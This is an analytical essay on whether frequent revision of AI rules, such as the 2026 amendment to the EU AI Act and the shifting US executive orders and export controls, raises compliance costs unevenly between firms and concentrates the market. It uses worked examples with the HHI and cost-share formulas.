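# Regulatory churn and market concentration under adaptive AI rules

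## The argument and the terms it uses

Adaptive regulation means rules that contain procedures for their own revision, such as a fixed review date, a trigger for review, or a power for officials to amend details without new legislation. It is attractive for artificial intelligence because the technology changes faster than legislatures act. One objection is that every revision costs firms money, and if that cost hurts small firms most, adaptive rules could make the AI market more concentrated.

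*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, shows how the cost arises. It amended the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI systems, partly because delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than legislators expected. Two hypothetical firms sell software for ranking job applicants. One has fifteen staff and yearly revenue of €2 million, while the other has a legal department and yearly revenue of €1 billion.

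Both firms read the same amendment. Hiring software counts as "high-risk" under the Act, and the duties for such systems now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Employers who use the software may now process sensitive personal data where strictly necessary to find and correct bias, so a supplier may want to review its contracts. The amendment replaces the duty to ensure that staff understand AI with a milder duty to take measures that support their understanding. It also bans certain systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. The ban concerns neither firm, but someone has to read it to establish that. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists eight changes for companies to prioritise. ACT's *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026), an industry association's guide, notes that the amendment became law less than a week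 before the old deadline.

The large firm gives the work to people who already do such work for a living, while at the small firm it falls to a founder or an outside lawyer. If the work cost each firm €20,000, it would take 1 per cent of the small firm's annual revenue and 0.002 per cent of the large firm's. The large firm would probably pay more than that, since it has more products to check, but its bill would have to reach €10 million to take the same share of revenue. Both firms had to read the amendment even though much of it lightened or postponed their duties.

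### The five premises

The argument that frequent revision concentrates the AI market goes from this pair of firms to a whole industry in five steps:

1. Adaptive AI rules change often.
2. Each change imposes an adjustment cost on the firms that must follow the rules.
3. That cost takes a larger share of a small firm's revenue than of a large firm's.
4. The difference is large enough to change the structure of the market.
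5. The resulting concentration matters for safety, for competition between AI labs and for public oversight.

The first four premises together imply that the market will end up more concentrated than it otherwise would, and this prediction fails if any one of them does. Procedures for revision do not by themselves produce frequent change, because a legislature can write a review clause into a law and then leave the law alone for a decade. The EU AI Act has such clauses, yet the 2026 amendment went through the ordinary legislative procedure. Adjustment costs can take the same share of every firm's revenue if a firm with fifty products has fifty times as much to check as a firm with one. Tiering, which means lighter duties or exemptions for firms or models below a set size, can spare small firms much of the work.

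A revision can take a larger share of a small firm's revenue than of a large firm's without changing the market. In the example, one revision costs the small firm 1 per cent of a year's revenue, once, and a firm can survive that. The market changes only if the cost makes some firms close, sell themselves to a rival or never start. Whether it does depends on how often the rules are revised and how thin the firms' margins are.

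Customers can add to the pressure. Eyal-Cohen (2018) discusses a car maker and its airbag supplier in *The Cost of Inexperience*, an article on the regulatory burdens of new firms. The article argues that a buyer who fears for its own reputation must check the supplier's regulatory compliance, and may find it cheaper to drop the supplier or do the work in-house. An employer choosing between the two hiring tools might reason the same way after each amendment. The small supplier would then lose sales in addition to paying its lawyer.

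The premise about safety, labs and oversight is a different kind of claim, because a reader can accept the prediction and still be indifferent to it or even welcome it. A regulator has fewer firms to watch in a market with three frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable AI models) than in one with thirty, but each of the three is richer and harder to replace. Proponents of the argument need a reason to think that these drawbacks outweigh the convenience.

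### Standing cost and adjustment cost

A firm's standing cost is what it pays each year to comply with rules that do not change: keeping records, testing systems, filing reports, and paying a compliance officer. Its adjustment cost is the additional amount it pays to adapt to one change in the rules.

Adjustment costs arise whether the new rule is good or bad, strict or lenient. *The Costs of Legal Change* (Van Alstine, 2001) describes several such costs. People must learn what the new law contains, and they are less certain than before about what it means. Organisations rearrange their internal work, and relationships between parties who had settled on terms under the old law are disrupted. Officials and firms also become more likely to misinterpret the law. *Treaty Law and Legal Transition Costs* (Van Alstine, 2002) adds the loss of the experience that everybody had built up under the old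 rules. Munger (2026), writing on the legal philosopher Bruno Leoni, divides the costs of any change in the law into switching, habit and resistance costs, and argues that each also weakens the moral authority that leads people to obey a law without enforcement.

A single amendment can therefore push the two costs in opposite directions. The milder duty on AI literacy probably lowers a firm's annual training costs, but the firm still has to find out what the new wording requires and whether its existing course is now more than it needs.

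How much a firm loses when a rule changes also depends on what it did to comply before. Shavell (2008), in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, distinguishes durable precautions from those that a firm must repeat. The standard example of a durable precaution is a smoke scrubber. A factory that keeps one for two periods pays for it once, but if a new rule forces a replacement in the second period, the factory pays for two. Checking a storage tank for leaks is a repeated precaution. The firm pays for each check when it makes it, so it has nothing to scrap when the rule changes. Shavell also counts staff training, reporting practices and the collection of data for regulators as durable, and most of what an AI company does to comply looks like these. If a firm designs its documentation around one version of a rule, the next version can make that documentation worthless.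 The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026), a think-tank paper from before the AI Act amendment passed, warned that companies that had already prepared for the August 2026 deadline might have to pay again.

### Market concentration

Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, which is the sum of the squared market shares of all the firms. Take a market of four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent:

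40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so the leader, with four times the share of the smallest firm, contributes sixteen times as much to the index. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, the highest possible value. Ten equal firms score 1,000, as in the Minneapolis Fed's *A widget example of the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2000). The US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024) classifies markets between 1,000 and 1,800 as moderately concentrated and those above 1,800 as highly concentrated, so the four-firm market is highly concentrated.

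If the smallest firm leaves the market after repeated rule changes, and its customers move to the other three in proportion to their size, the shares become roughly 44, 33 and 22 per cent and the index rises to about 3,580. American competition authorities presume that a merger in a highly concentrated market is likely to enhance market power if it raises the index by more than 100 points, but they make no such presumption about a rise that results from regulation.

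The index is reliable only if the market is defined well. A company may hold a large share of hiring software sales but a trivial share of all AI software sales, and the two calculations can lead to opposite conclusions.

### Three comparisons that often run together

People who say that regulation favours "big companies" or "the established players" may be making any of three comparisons, and support for one is not support for the others.

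The comparison between large and small firms is about size, measured by revenue, staff, or the number of products over which a firm can spread a fixed cost. The premise about shares of revenue concerns only this comparison.

An incumbent is a firm already established in a market, and an entrant is a firm trying to get in. Either can be any size. A large software company launching its first hiring tool is an entrant, and a fifteen-person company that has sold one for ten years is an incumbent. Eyal-Cohen accordingly defines newcomers by their lack of experience, and notes that a mature firm can be inexperienced in a new field while a start-up's managers may know it well.

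A rule change can hurt either the incumbent or the entrant. In Eyal-Cohen's example, it favours the incumbent. Two companies are developing delivery drones, and the newcomer has the better drone but must learn aviation and safety rules from scratch. Its rival has made industrial drones for years, knows those rules and is better placed to cope when they change. In Shavell's example, the change hurts the incumbent, because a factory that complied with the old rule buys two scrubbers, while a factory built after the change buys only one, of the better and cheaper type. Which firm is hurt depends on what compliance consists of. The incumbent keeps its advantage through every revision if compliance is mostly general skill in reading rules and dealing with regulators, but if it is mostly equipment, templates and procedures that fit one version of the rules, each revision destroys some of the incumbent's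 investment and none of the entrant's.

Lawmakers can soften the second effect by grandfathering, which lets those who complied with the old rule carry on under it. Incumbents then avoid the cost of change, and only entrants have to meet the new requirement. In the drone case, the existing rules did not cover widespread commercial delivery, so the newcomer might need a revision before it could sell its product widely.

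The distinction between having more rules and changing rules more often matters most for adaptive regulation and is the easiest to overlook. Lawmakers can leave a long rulebook unchanged for twenty years or rewrite a short one every year. A firm would pay €100,000 a year under a rulebook that costs that much to follow and never changes, and the same under one with a standing cost of €40,000 and three revisions a year at €20,000 each. To lower the firm's costs, a government would have to cut duties in the first case and make revisions less frequent in the second.

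Much of the public argument concerns the amount of regulation. EPICENTER's think-tank paper *Europe's TechReg Paradox* (2025) cites Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, which counted around 100 technology-focused laws and over 270 regulators across the EU. The paper argues that large firms can absorb the costs while young ones may stay away. This is a claim about the standing cost of regulation, and it doesn't show whether a yearly review makes things worse. The research on banks and on privacy law mostly measures the level of compliance cost or the effect of a single reform, so using it to argue against frequent revision requires the further assumption that the cost of adapting falls on firms in the same pattern as the cost of complying.

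### Why the effect is hard to see

A company that closes leaves behind creditors, former staff and an entry in a register, but there is no such record of a company whose would-be founder read the rules and took a job elsewhere. The HHI also misses these companies because it includes only firms that exist. Had a fifth firm entered the market of four and taken 10 points of share from the leader, the index would have fallen from 3,000 to 2,400. If the rules deter that firm, the index stays at 3,000, and an observer has no reason to suspect that the market lost an entrant.

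A second gap arises because impact assessments, in which governments estimate what a proposed law will cost and achieve, usually cover one rule at a time. Five modest revisions in five years therefore produce five separate estimates, and nobody calculates the total cost to a firm that must comply with all of them. The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, complains that EU bodies rarely evaluate cumulative compliance burdens systematically. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) notes that the European Commission left that question to a wider "fitness check" of the EU's digital rules, which the Commission planned to adopt in early 2027.

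Assessments sometimes omit the cost of change. The Commission expected the package of digital reforms that included the AI Act amendment to save businesses €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. According to the Jacques Delors Centre, the Commission made that estimate without a full impact assessment and counted only savings. It mentioned adaptation costs once, saying they would be limited because the changes were targeted.

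The missing record is also a problem for the argument's supporters. They cannot observe whether a firm never formed because a rule change deterred it, because investors turned it down or because nobody had the idea. They have to infer whether rule changes kept firms out by comparing markets or periods that are similar in most respects but differ in how often the rules changed.

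## How AI rules are revised, and when revision becomes churn

Regulatory churn means frequent changes to what firms must do, whether officials planned them, a new government reversed its predecessor, or a court struck down a rule. All of these changes cost firms money, but only those made through a law's own revision procedures count against adaptive regulation. Comparing periods by how often the rules changed therefore requires a record of each change and the procedure behind it.

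### The routes by which AI rules change

An ordinary new law can change anything, but it usually takes the longest. In the EU, the European Commission proposes a text, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must adopt the same version of it. The AI Act amendment of July 2026, commonly known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force about eight months after the Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025 (*Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2025).

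The Commission can use a delegated act to change non-essential parts of an EU law without a new legislative procedure. Its most important such power under the AI Act concerns Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, which includes hiring software. The Commission may add a use only if it falls within one of eight areas that the legislators fixed and carries at least as much risk as the uses already listed. To delete one, it must show that the use is no longer high-risk and that overall protection would not fall. The amendment restates the rule that Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and that either can extend this period by three more. Firms therefore get some months of warning, unless both institutions tell the Commission early that they have no objection.

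Implementing acts are narrower. The Commission uses them to make a law apply the same way in every member state, for instance by prescribing a form, and they do not change the law's text.

Some documents change what a sensible firm does without changing the law. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and the authorities presume that a firm following one complies with the matching duties. Codes of practice are voluntary and show firms one way to comply. The Commission also publishes guidelines on how it interprets the law. A firm that wrote its own risk-management procedure in 2025 may rewrite it when a standard appears, because following the standard is the easiest way to prove compliance.

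In the United States, much of the change in AI rules comes from the president and federal agencies. A president can sign an executive order without a vote in Congress, and a successor can revoke it just as easily. Courts can change rules even faster. In July 2020 the EU's Court of Justice struck down Privacy Shield, which thousands of companies used to send personal data to the United States, and allowed no transition period.

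A scheduled review only obliges officials to consider whether a rule should change. *Article 112* of the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to assess the high-risk list and the list of prohibited practices once a year. By 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, the Commission must also evaluate broader parts of the law. It can amend the high-risk list by delegated act, but amending the prohibitions requires a new law.

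### How much room EU digital laws leave for revision

Thibault Schrepel, a law professor, argued in *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act* (2025) that no AI law can be future-proof and that the EU must choose between rigidity and adaptability. In 2026 he assessed the adaptability of eight digital laws that the EU adopted between 2022 and 2024, checking each against 14 criteria. The laws included the AI Act, the Digital Markets Act on large platforms and the Cyber Resilience Act on the security of digital products.

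Three of the criteria concern monitoring: whether regulators must collect data on a law's effects, whether the data arrive in real time, and whether machines can read them. Three more cover what triggers a revision, such as an indicator or a fixed date, and whether the review is mandatory. Another four cover the instruments for making a change, which parts of the law they can change, and whether duties can become lighter as well as stricter. The last four concern institutions: who proposes changes, who may start a revision, whether officials must consult the people affected, and whether they must assess the impact first.

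Nearly all of the eight laws have review dates, typically every three to five years, and most require officials to monitor at least some effects. Only the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, comes close to real-time monitoring, and only the AI Act and the Chips Act, on semiconductors, define indicators for judging whether the law works. Under all eight, only the Commission can formally start a revision. The AI Act goes furthest in several respects, since it combines yearly and four-yearly reviews and has a board of member-state representatives that can recommend amendments. The 14 criteria measure a law's capacity for revision, not how often it is revised.

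Schrepel's strongest example in favor of adaptability is the drafting of the AI Act. The Commission's draft of April 2021 classified AI systems by purpose. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and a single model could now help with a diagnosis, write a story and produce software, so it did not fit a single class. Parliament added a chapter on general-purpose models. That redesign wasted little compliance work because the Act was not yet law. A similar redesign two years after adoption would have been much more expensive.

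He also sees the danger on the other side. If rules tracked every movement in the market, firms would face requirements in constant flux, which would upset their planning and discourage innovation. His remedy is to make the conditions and procedure of change predictable. Legal certainty, on his reading of the EU court's case law, requires that firms can know their obligations precisely, and the obligations themselves may change. (He answers the worry about small firms separately, by comparing the cost of revision with the cost of obsolete rules.)

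### Changes to the EU AI Act

Most of the dates below come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. "Original timetable" marks duties that started on the dates set in the 2024 law.

| Date | What happened | Route |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions and the duty on AI literacy start to apply | Original timetable |
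| February 2025 | The Commission publishes guidelines on the prohibitions and on what counts as an AI system | Guidelines |
| July 2025 | The Commission publishes a code of practice for general-purpose models | Code of practice |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models start to apply | Original timetable |
| 20 May 2026 | The Commission delivers its first yearly review and changes nothing | Scheduled review |
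| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus moves the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, and softens the literacy duty | New legislation |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and enforcement, start to apply | Original timetable |
| October 2026 | The first harmonised standard appears, on quality management | Standard |
| 2 December 2026 | A ninth prohibition, on AI that generates intimate images without consent or child abuse material, starts to apply | New legislation (the Omnibus) |

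Firms had known the dates marked "original timetable" since July 2024, but the Omnibus upset their plans. The Omnibus stemmed from a delay in producing standards for high-risk systems. In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver the standards by April 2025, but they missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025. Without the standards, suppliers of high-risk systems would have had to work out for themselves what the Act's general requirements meant in practice.

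The Commission first proposed an adaptive start date for the high-risk duties. They would apply some months after it had confirmed that standards and other support were available, and no later than a fixed final date. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates, with the later one for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Fixed dates let firms plan, whereas the Commission's proposal would have tied the start of their duties to an announcement whose date nobody could know in advance. However, the legislators may have to amend the law again if the standards are still missing in 2027.

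Officials conducted the yearly review while the legislators negotiated. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) draws on consultations with member states and a review of 3,791 AI incidents recorded in an OECD database between January 2024 and May 2025. Almost half of the incidents fell outside the Act or under other EU laws, and about 30 per cent merited closer analysis. Most member states wanted no change, because the high-risk duties did not yet apply and enforcement of the prohibitions had not begun. The Commission flagged several uses for further monitoring, including scams and political deepfakes, and noted one potential gap in the prohibitions, namely systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child abuse material.

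By then the legislators had already dealt with that gap. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, a repost of Parliament's press release, describes the provisional deal of 7 May, which contained the ban. The Commission sent its review to the Council 13 days later, too late to have caused the ban. But the legislators mentioned the duty to keep the prohibitions under review in the amendment's preamble, so the review clause may have made the ban easier to propose.

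Lawyers disagree about how much the Omnibus changed. National Law Review calls it the first substantive amendment to the Act and warns companies against treating it as a broad pause. Raposo's commentary *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) finds the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels only bought itself time. Both can be true for a firm, because the duties that Raposo considers excessive remain and the firm still has to redo its plans. If Raposo is right, another amendment is likely.

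The adaptive procedures will face a harder test in the next two years than in the first two. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must adopt delegated acts that identify where product-safety laws overlap with the AI Act, so that some duties can lapse for the products concerned. It must publish guidelines on overlapping duties by 1 August 2027, and guidance on monitoring products after sale, with a voluntary template, by 2 September. Further delegated acts will add AI requirements to the rules for machinery and must apply by August 2028, when the broader four-yearly review is also due. The Omnibus lengthened the list of possible changes in some places, but it also removed three of the Commission's powers to adopt implementing acts.

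### Changes in the United States

In the United States, the federal government and the fifty states all make AI rules. The table covers prominent changes from 2025 and 2026. "Direct intervention" means action aimed at a single company.

| Date | What happened | Route |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | President Trump revokes President Biden's executive order on AI safety | Executive order |
| May 2025 | The Commerce Department drops a Biden-era export rule on AI chips and model weights, two days before firms had to comply | Agency decision |
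| August 2025 | Colorado postpones its law on high-risk AI from February to June 2026 | State legislation |
| August 2025 | A federal judge strikes down a California law on election deepfakes | Court ruling |
| September 2025 | California adopts transparency duties for frontier developers, starting in January 2026 | State legislation |
| December 2025 | Trump signs an order meant to curb state AI laws | Executive order |
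| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs an order for voluntary review of new models before release | Executive order |
| 12 June 2026 | The White House imposes export controls on two Anthropic models | Direct intervention |
| Late June 2026 | The administration presses OpenAI to limit a new model to about 20 approved partners | Direct intervention |
| 26 June 2026 | The administration partly lifts the controls on Anthropic | Direct intervention |
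| August 2026 | The voluntary testing framework is ready | Follow-up to the June order |

The federal government changed course twice. As The Week's *AI* recounts, Trump spent most of his second term championing the industry, until concern about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model made the White House consider formal reviews. Fortune (2026) reported in early May that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, called the AI Safety Institute under Biden, would evaluate some models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before deployment. Later that month the White House invited company leaders to watch the president sign an executive order, but according to Lawfare it cancelled the signing about three hours beforehand, when some of them were already flying to Washington.

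Trump signed a softer version on 2 June. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) highlights a clause stating that nothing in the order authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models. Companies could reasonably conclude that review would be voluntary. Ten days later the White House restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after Amazon's chief executive raised security concerns with the Treasury Secretary. Two weeks after that, it allowed Anthropic to share Mythos 5 with more than 100 approved companies but kept Fable 5 blocked without a public explanation.

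The industry objected more to how the government intervened than to how strict it was. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026) summarises Politico interviews in which executives said the ad hoc approach did more damage than anything the Biden administration had proposed. One described "a de facto European-style licensing regime". Paul Lekas of the Software and Information Industry Association, a trade body, asked for a formal process instead of one-off licences. An adviser to several labs thought companies were afraid to press for clarity in case the government retaliated.

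These witnesses have interests of their own. The executives spoke anonymously about a government that was restricting their products, and Saif Khan, who called the approach "opaque, almost vibes-based", had advised the Commerce Department under Biden. Dean Ball, who wrote Trump's AI Action Plan and was about to join OpenAI, thought the security concerns were entirely legitimate and the response was probably an overreaction. Still, the dates support the complaint about unpredictability, whatever the witnesses' motives. In mid-June, Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) had already described company-specific interventions outside formal rulemaking, with few published standards. By August the framework was finished, but Fortune (2026) reported that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, was still asking for clear rules instead of "constantly changing dictates".

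### Adaptive procedure or political reversal

None of the American changes in the table came from a scheduled review. Three of the federal entries undo earlier federal decisions: the revocation of Biden's order, the withdrawal of the chip rule and the partial lifting of the controls on Anthropic. The export controls and the pressure on OpenAI conflicted with a voluntary scheme that was only weeks old. The testing framework comes closest to planned adaptation, since the June order had set a deadline of 1 August for it. California's law requires a state agency to advise every year from 2027 on whether the law's definitions need updating, but this requirement has not yet led to any changes.

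The EU record is harder to classify. The same institutions that had passed the AI Act amended it through the Omnibus because preparations were late, not because of an American-style political reversal or a review clause. Adaptive design was partly responsible. Legislators had left the technical detail to standards that did not yet exist, so that it could be kept up to date, and the law's timetable then depended on how fast committees worked. A critic of adaptive regulation can fairly count the postponement as a drawback of leaving detail for later. But the yearly review, which critics would expect to produce constant change, recommended almost none.

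The premise that adaptive AI rules change often is only partly right. AI rules have changed often, but the most abrupt changes came from the US federal government, which has hardly any formal procedure for revising them, and the largest change to the EU's AI Act went through ordinary legislation. This is weak evidence that adaptive procedures keep rules stable, because the United States and the EU differ in much besides their review clauses, and the AI Act's delegated powers will be used more in 2027 and 2028 than they have been so far.

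### Measuring churn

A simple count of rule changes gives a postponement that affects thousands of firms the same weight as a ban that affects two. For each period, a better measure would record the number of substantive changes, the share of firms each one affects, the notice those firms get, and how much of their earlier compliance work becomes useless.

A change is substantive if it alters what at least some firms must do, what they may do, or by when. Changes should be counted by duty rather than by legal text. The Omnibus is a single text, but it makes at least five changes: two postponements, a new ban, a weaker literacy duty, and a wider permission to process sensitive data to correct bias.

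Adding up the shares of firms affected gives the number of changes that the average firm faces. Suppose 200 companies sell hiring software. In one year the legislators postpone a deadline for all of them, the Commission adds a duty that concerns 40, and a ban concerns 2:

200/200 + 40/200 + 2/200 = 1 + 0.2 + 0.01 = 1.21

The simple count is three, but the average firm faced little more than one. Weighting by revenue would give a different result, because the June export controls fell on one developer that is a tiny share of all AI firms but accounts for a large share of frontier revenue. The count by firm is the relevant one for the argument about small firms.

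For a new duty, notice runs from the publication of the final text to the day the duty applies. The ban in the Omnibus gave firms 131 days, from 24 July to 2 December 2026. For a postponement, notice should run to the old deadline, because a careful firm will have finished its preparations by then. By that measure, the Omnibus gave nine days' notice of its postponement. The new date, sixteen months away, was far more help to firms that had done nothing than to firms that were ready.

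Proposals belong in a separate column. From November 2025, suppliers of high-risk systems knew that the August deadline might move, but they could not rely on a delay, and Parliament did not adopt its final position until 16 June. A firm must then either pay to prepare for a duty that may not come or risk being unprepared if the deadline stays. The cancelled signing ceremony in Washington would also appear in this column, since companies had spent time on an order that changed before anyone signed it.

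Some of the data already exist in Digital Policy Alert's public tracker, which logs regulatory events by date, instrument and branch of government. A researcher would have to recode such entries before sorting changes by route. For example, the tracker files its entry *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* under cybersecurity regulation and the executive branch, although Parliament and the Council adopted the law and most of it concerns matters other than cybersecurity.

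Wasted work is the hardest of the four to measure because it appears in no official source. When the Commerce Department dropped the chip rule two days before the compliance date, exporters that had prepared for it lost most of what they had spent, while those that had waited lost almost nothing. To estimate these losses, a researcher would need to ask firms before each change what they had spent, and again afterwards how much of the work they could still use.

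## What a rule change costs a firm

Part of a firm's adjustment cost is the work that a new rule makes useless. The firm also has to learn about the change, decide what it means for its products, and replace the old work.

Suppose the EU requires sellers of hiring software to report how often their tools wrongly reject older applicants. At the fifteen-person company, someone reads the rule and concludes that it applies. A lawyer advises on the unclear parts, such as who counts as older. An engineer then compares what the company already does with what the rule requires (a gap analysis) and finds that the test data contain no ages. The company collects new data, tests the software again, and rewrites its technical documentation, customer instructions and contracts. Finally, it retrains its customer support staff.

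The OECD's *Regulatory Compliance Cost Assessment Guidance* (2014) gives officials a similar checklist. The list for businesses begins with getting to know the requirements and ends with redesigning the compliance strategy after a review. The guidance treats the early steps as largely short-term costs that firms pay after a new rule is introduced and again if they later revise their strategy. When regulators revise rules frequently, firms pay these costs every year or two.

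The cost depends partly on notice, because firms are likely to hire outside advisers when heavy duties arrive with little warning. It also depends, as with Shavell's factory, on what the firm did to comply with the old rule. If the hiring company had already recorded applicants' ages, it would only need to run another test.

One amendment can affect many parts of a company. *Up to Code*, from the Kenan Institute, a business research centre at the University of North Carolina, mentions the US Food and Drug Administration's 2007 changes to its manufacturing rules for medicines, which affected drug makers' quality control, facility design and staff training.

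### The cost as a share of revenue

A simple formula turns the cost of one change into a yearly burden:

cost as a share of revenue = (F + nA)/R + v

F is the standing cost in dollars per year, n the number of changes per year, A the adjustment cost of one change, and R the firm's yearly revenue. The last term, v, covers compliance costs that grow in proportion to revenue, such as checking how each new customer uses the product.

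Two invented companies show how it works. One has revenue of $5 million and the other $5 billion. For both, F is $300,000, A is $400,000 and v is 0.2 per cent. With one change every four years, n is 0.25 and the small company pays

($300,000 + 0.25 × $400,000)/$5,000,000 + 0.2% = 8% + 0.2% = 8.2%

| Yearly revenue | One change in four years | One change a year | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 8.2% | 14.2% | 6 points |
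| $5 billion | 0.208% | 0.214% | 0.006 points |

The additional changes cost each company $300,000 a year. If the small company has a 10 per cent margin, that is more than half its profit, but it would hardly affect the large one. A rise in v would take the same extra share from both.

This result follows from the example's assumption that a change costs both companies $400,000, even though one has a thousand times the revenue of the other. The example probably also exaggerates the burden on small firms. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which reviews studies of the EU's privacy law, concludes that uniform duties burden small firms more but that the measured effects are modest.

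A firm that answers to several regulators faces the rule changes of all of them. Research summarised by the Kenan Institute found that overlapping regulators deter new firms from entering and make small firms more likely to leave. Those studies concern overlap rather than rule changes, and some regulators may never change their rules, but each additional regulator is another possible source of changes.

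Officials assess rules one at a time, so small revisions can go without a full assessment. According to the OECD, the American system requires a full cost-benefit analysis only for rules that officials expect to cost more than $100 million a year. A regulator could make four revisions in a year that each cost $80 million ($400,000 for each of 200 firms), or $320 million in total, without having to analyse any of them fully.

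### How the cost grows with size

To allow for a large company's extra products, documents and staff, let A grow with revenue:

A = aR^b

Here a is a constant and b measures how fast the cost rises with size. The yearly burden of n changes, as a share of revenue, is then

nA/R = naR^(b−1)

If b is below 1, the exponent is negative and the share shrinks as revenue grows, so small firms pay a larger share of their revenue than large firms do. If b equals 1, revenue drops out and every firm pays the same share. If b is above 1, large firms pay the larger share.

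The table holds the small company's cost at $400,000 per change, which is 8 per cent of its revenue with one change a year, and shows what the company with $5 billion in revenue would pay.

| b | Large company's cost per change | Share of its revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $400,000 | 0.008% |
| 0.5 | $12.6 million | 0.25% |
| 0.8 | $100 million | 2% |
| 1 | $400 million | 8% |
| 1.1 | $798 million | 16% |

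A rule change can take a larger share of a small firm's revenue even when a large firm pays far more in total. At b = 0.8, a company with 1,000 times the revenue of a small one pays about 250 times as much per change, but the small company pays four times the share of its revenue. The two hiring-software firms have revenues of €2 million and €1 billion. Suppose the larger one has fifty times as many products and pays fifty times as much per amendment. Then b is log 50 divided by log 500, or about 0.63, and the small firm pays ten times the share of its revenue.

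A single value of b is a simplification, because the tasks scale differently. Reading the text costs about the same at any firm, while the cost of retraining depends on the number of staff and the cost of retesting on the number of products. If a change costs every firm $350,000 for reading, legal advice and redesign, plus 1 per cent of revenue for everything else, the company with $5 million in revenue pays 8 per cent of it, the company with $5 billion pays 1.007 per cent, and one with $50 billion pays 1.0007 per cent. Such a change would put the small company at a serious disadvantage but make almost no difference between the two large ones.

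Perhaps b can exceed 1. The economist Ronald Coase, whom Eyal-Cohen quotes, wrote in 1937 that the costs of organising a firm and its losses from mistakes seem to rise as its transactions become more varied and widely spread. A conglomerate may have to trace one new definition through dozens of products in several countries and get several departments to agree on what it means. Lawmakers can also deliberately raise b by exempting small firms.

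The cost of a rule change also depends on what help a firm can get from outside suppliers. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contrasts AI rules, for which small firms must pay consultants or build expertise from scratch, with tax, where every firm can turn to an established accounting industry. The economist Steven Davis (2017), in *Regulatory Complexity and Policy Uncertainty*, reports about 4,400 changes to the US tax code from 2000 to 2010, more than one a day. Some 94 per cent of individual taxpayers used a preparer or tax software for returns processed in 2013. This figure is a sign of excessive complexity, as Davis argues, but it also shows how small taxpayers cope with constant change. A software company can interpret each amendment once and spread the cost over all its customers.

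*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) argues that AI developers will have little choice but to automate compliance because human experts cannot keep up with large, constantly changing systems. If vendors charge for these tools by usage, a compliance cost that was the same for every firm becomes roughly proportional to revenue. Usage pricing requires many customers under the same rule, which a patchwork of state laws may not provide.

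### Economies of experience

Knowing the rules can also give a firm an advantage, whatever its size. Eyal-Cohen calls this "economies of experience" and traces it to age and scope. An older firm has already paid to learn the rules, has procedures for following them and knows the officials. A firm with a related product can reuse its knowledge, as a maker of apple juice can when it starts making orange juice. Similarly, a company that has documented one high-risk AI system has a template for the next.

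The cost per unit falls as a firm gains experience, but Eyal-Cohen argues that it can eventually rise again as old firms accumulate bureaucracy, duplicated work and staff who defend their own positions. Eyal-Cohen still expects experience to favour established firms in most cases.

The claim that matters most for churn is that experienced firms adapt faster to new or altered rules, but Eyal-Cohen offers little evidence for it. The footnote cites an article on introducing financial rules in stages, and the cited passage is about what regulators learn over time, not how quickly firms adapt. The claim is more plausible when a revision keeps the old rule's structure than when it makes a firm's templates and procedures useless.

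### Whether churn erodes a head start

Frequent rule changes can also hurt incumbents, as they did the factory that had to buy a second scrubber. An entrant has to learn the rules once whether or not they have changed, but an incumbent has to learn them again after each change.

In this example, two firms are the same size, so differences in their compliance costs come from experience rather than size. Learning the rulebook from scratch costs $1 million, and adapting to one change costs $400,000. The incumbent learned the rules long ago, and the entrant arrives during the first year of a five-year period.

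| Over five years | Incumbent pays | Entrant pays | Entrant's disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No changes | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |
| One change a year, the first just before entry | $2 million | $2.6 million | $0.6 million |

Churn narrows the entrant's disadvantage by $400,000 but raises its total cost by $1.6 million. An entrant that mainly fears being undercut by a rival is better off with churn, but one with few customers and little cash is worse off. If adapting to each revision cost as much as learning the rules from scratch, the disadvantage would vanish and both firms would pay $5 million.

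Frequent change can therefore weaken incumbents as a group while also burdening small firms. A large software company moving into hiring tools would benefit most, since it can easily afford to comply and the existing sellers' lead has shrunk. A small, long-established seller would suffer most, because complying with each change costs a large share of its revenue and the change makes its experience less valuable.

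The calculation so far assumes that the incumbent hears of each change when everyone else does, but Eyal-Cohen gives reasons to doubt that. Comments on draft US rules come mostly from existing firms and their trade associations, which also talk to officials informally, and established firms often win seats on advisory councils. Newcomers rarely take part, and some learn of a rule only after breaking it.

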